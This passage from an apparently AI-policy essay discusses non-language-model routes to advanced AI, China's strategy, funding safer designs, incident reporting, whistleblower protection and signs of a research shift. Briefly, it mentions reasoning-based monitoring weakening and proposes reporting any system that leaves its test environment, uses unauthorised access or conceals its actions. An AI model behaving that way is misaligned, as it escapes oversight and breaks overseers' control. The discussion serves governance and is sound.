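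The evidence shows interest in other routes but doesn't show how large the effort is. Hannas and colleagues searched for papers on both general AI and language models, reviewed 63, and picked out 24 that addressed the models' weaknesses. Several of the 24 propose improvements to language models, such as making them cheaper to adapt, rather than a replacement. Official plans were also mixed. In a 2023 plan from Beijing's city government, four of the five items in the relevant section concerned large language models, and only the fifth called for "new paths".

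The study compares this strategy with China's early investment in solar panels, which gave it at least 75% of world production. The analogy is weak because nobody knows which alternative to language models will work, whereas solar panels already worked and China's task was to make them better and cheaper.

China's most visible successes since then have been language models. They have gained customers abroad since DeepSeek released R1. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters. Tang Jie, one of the scientists in the study, argued that human-level AI would have to be "embodied in the world", but he also founded the language-model company Zhipu, now called Z.AI. AsiaOne reports that Chinese authorities have talked to Z.AI and other companies about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The other routes have not yet given China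 the early lead that Hannas and colleagues thought possible, though this does not show that China has abandoned them.

Spreading money widely also makes it more likely that somebody reaches human-level AI. Suppose five neglected routes each have a 5% chance of success without public funding and a 10% chance with it, independently of one another. Funding all five raises the chance of at least one success from 23% to 41%. RAND would count that as a benefit, but it is also a drawback for anyone who thinks that some of the five are much more dangerous than language models.

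### Favouring safer routes

A government that cares about this difference could give more support to the routes it considers safer, through grants, free time on public computers and contracts, without banning any others. Bengio's Scientist AI is an obvious candidate. Funding could also go to designs whose goals people can read, or to research on making today's language models easier to monitor.

The first difficulty is deciding which route is safer. In mid-2025, a good argument for language models was that people could monitor them by reading their reasoning. By December 2026, AISI had found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists ten proposed routes to advanced AI and notes "pervasive disagreement" over whether many of them, or even all, can work. Ranking the routes by safety is harder still, because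 it requires forecasting how each system would behave if it worked.

Governments may also disagree about what safety means, so Chinese and American officials could both fund "safer" AI but support quite different systems. Zhu argues that general AI should have its own values to guide its learning, because people will not trust a system that doesn't share theirs. Hannas and colleagues point out that this approach would also suit China's leaders, who find it hard to censor a language model whose workings nobody understands.

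Even a correct choice may not help if the safer route is slower. Suppose the dangerous route will reach human level in five years and the safer one in eight. Funding that makes the safer research 1.5 times as fast would cut its time to 5.3 years, which is still too late. The subsidy would have to be larger, or something else would have to delay the dangerous route. The safer system could still be useful before it caught up if it could check the work of more capable systems.

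These problems are good reasons not to commit to a single favoured route, but they are much weaker reasons not to fund safety properties on whichever route they can be found. A prize for working out what a JEPA's internal codes represent would be very useful if world models succeed, and would waste little money if they don't. Public bodies could also buy AI only from suppliers that let outsiders inspect a system's goals and test whether it accepts shutdown. Supporters of every route would then have a reason to work on safety, and officials would not have to guess which route will succeed.

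### Measures that work on any route

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from uncertainty about the route to AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should try to avoid disaster on the way to AGI "regardless of the course it takes". Their strategy would make the country's AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter enemies' AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival has less to gain from attacking. It does not aim to win the race or slow it. The strategy should help against hostile states on almost any route, but it offers less protection against an AI far more capable than the people and software defending against it.

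A duty to report incidents can work on any route if it depends on what happened and not on the size of the model. The harm requirement in California's law excluded the break-in at Hugging Face. A better rule would cover any system that leaves its test environment, uses access that nobody gave it or conceals what it is doing. Reports would then reveal problems with world models and brain-like systems too.

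Whistleblower protection becomes more important when the advance is an idea, because the first people to recognise it will be those who work on it. The protection should cover more than illegal acts, since it may be legal to train a small system that outperforms the largest models and tell nobody. An employee worried about that should be able to inform a public body in confidence without losing their job or being sued over trade secrets.

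Outside evaluators also need access to systems before release. In November, Anthropic had a model that scored well above anything it had put on sale, so anyone who tested only its products was testing weaker systems than the company had. The White House accord's request for outside assessment covers only the companies that signed it. A law could give evaluators access to any system that passed an agreed test of ability, however it was built. Evaluators would need to retest systems that keep learning.

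Officials can also rehearse for a change of route. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advise the US president during an imagined AI crisis. Each scenario is also an event that would indicate movement toward a world transformed by AI. One useful exercise would start with a credible report that an unknown laboratory had matched the best models with a few hundred chips. It would show participants whether anyone had the authority to enter the laboratory.

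### Signs of a change

Some signs of a new route would be visible to outsiders, but most would appear first inside the organisation concerned.

| Sign | Who would probably see it first |
|---|---|
| A small model matches the frontier without training on a larger model's answers | Its developer, then independent testers |
| Ability rises sharply while pretraining loss and compute stay flat | The developer, since outsiders rarely see the loss |
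| A system learns a job over months without forgetting older skills | The developer, then employers who use it |
| Robots do varied housework in homes they have never seen | Robot companies, then customers and safety regulators |
| A leading company moves most of its chips from pretraining to simulators or a new design | Its staff and cloud suppliers |
| Specialists in one field stop publishing or join the same start-up | Other researchers and investors |
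| A system with no human text learns to talk from about as much experience as a child has | The people who built it |

Each of these could be a false alarm. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 while staying below the EU's compute threshold, but it followed the same route, since both were language models trained to reason. Investigators would need to find out how a small model got its abilities, because copying a larger model's answers gives much less reason for alarm than a new way of learning.

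Small models could also become dominant because large ones stop improving. *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025) describes three possible futures, and small systems dominate in two of them. In one, developers run out of useful data. In the other, they have enough data but no method that can learn efficiently from more of it. Larger models stay important only if both data and methods improve. A shift to small models because large ones have stalled is therefore a very different sign from a small model overtaking large ones that are still improving.

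One of these signs has appeared before. OpenAI's reasoning models scored much higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, and the company knew this long before it published the losses. Outsiders could see the scores but had to infer the cause. If regulators had received both the scores and the losses in confidence, they could have recognised sooner that pretraining was no longer the main source of progress.

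A group working with ten chips would give outsiders the least to notice. Its electricity bill would look ordinary, its cloud supplier would have no reason to ask questions, and no law based on compute or revenue would apply to it. The first warning would probably come from a member of the group or a friend they had told. It would be useful only if that person knew whom to contact and the recipient could judge whether the claim was plausible.
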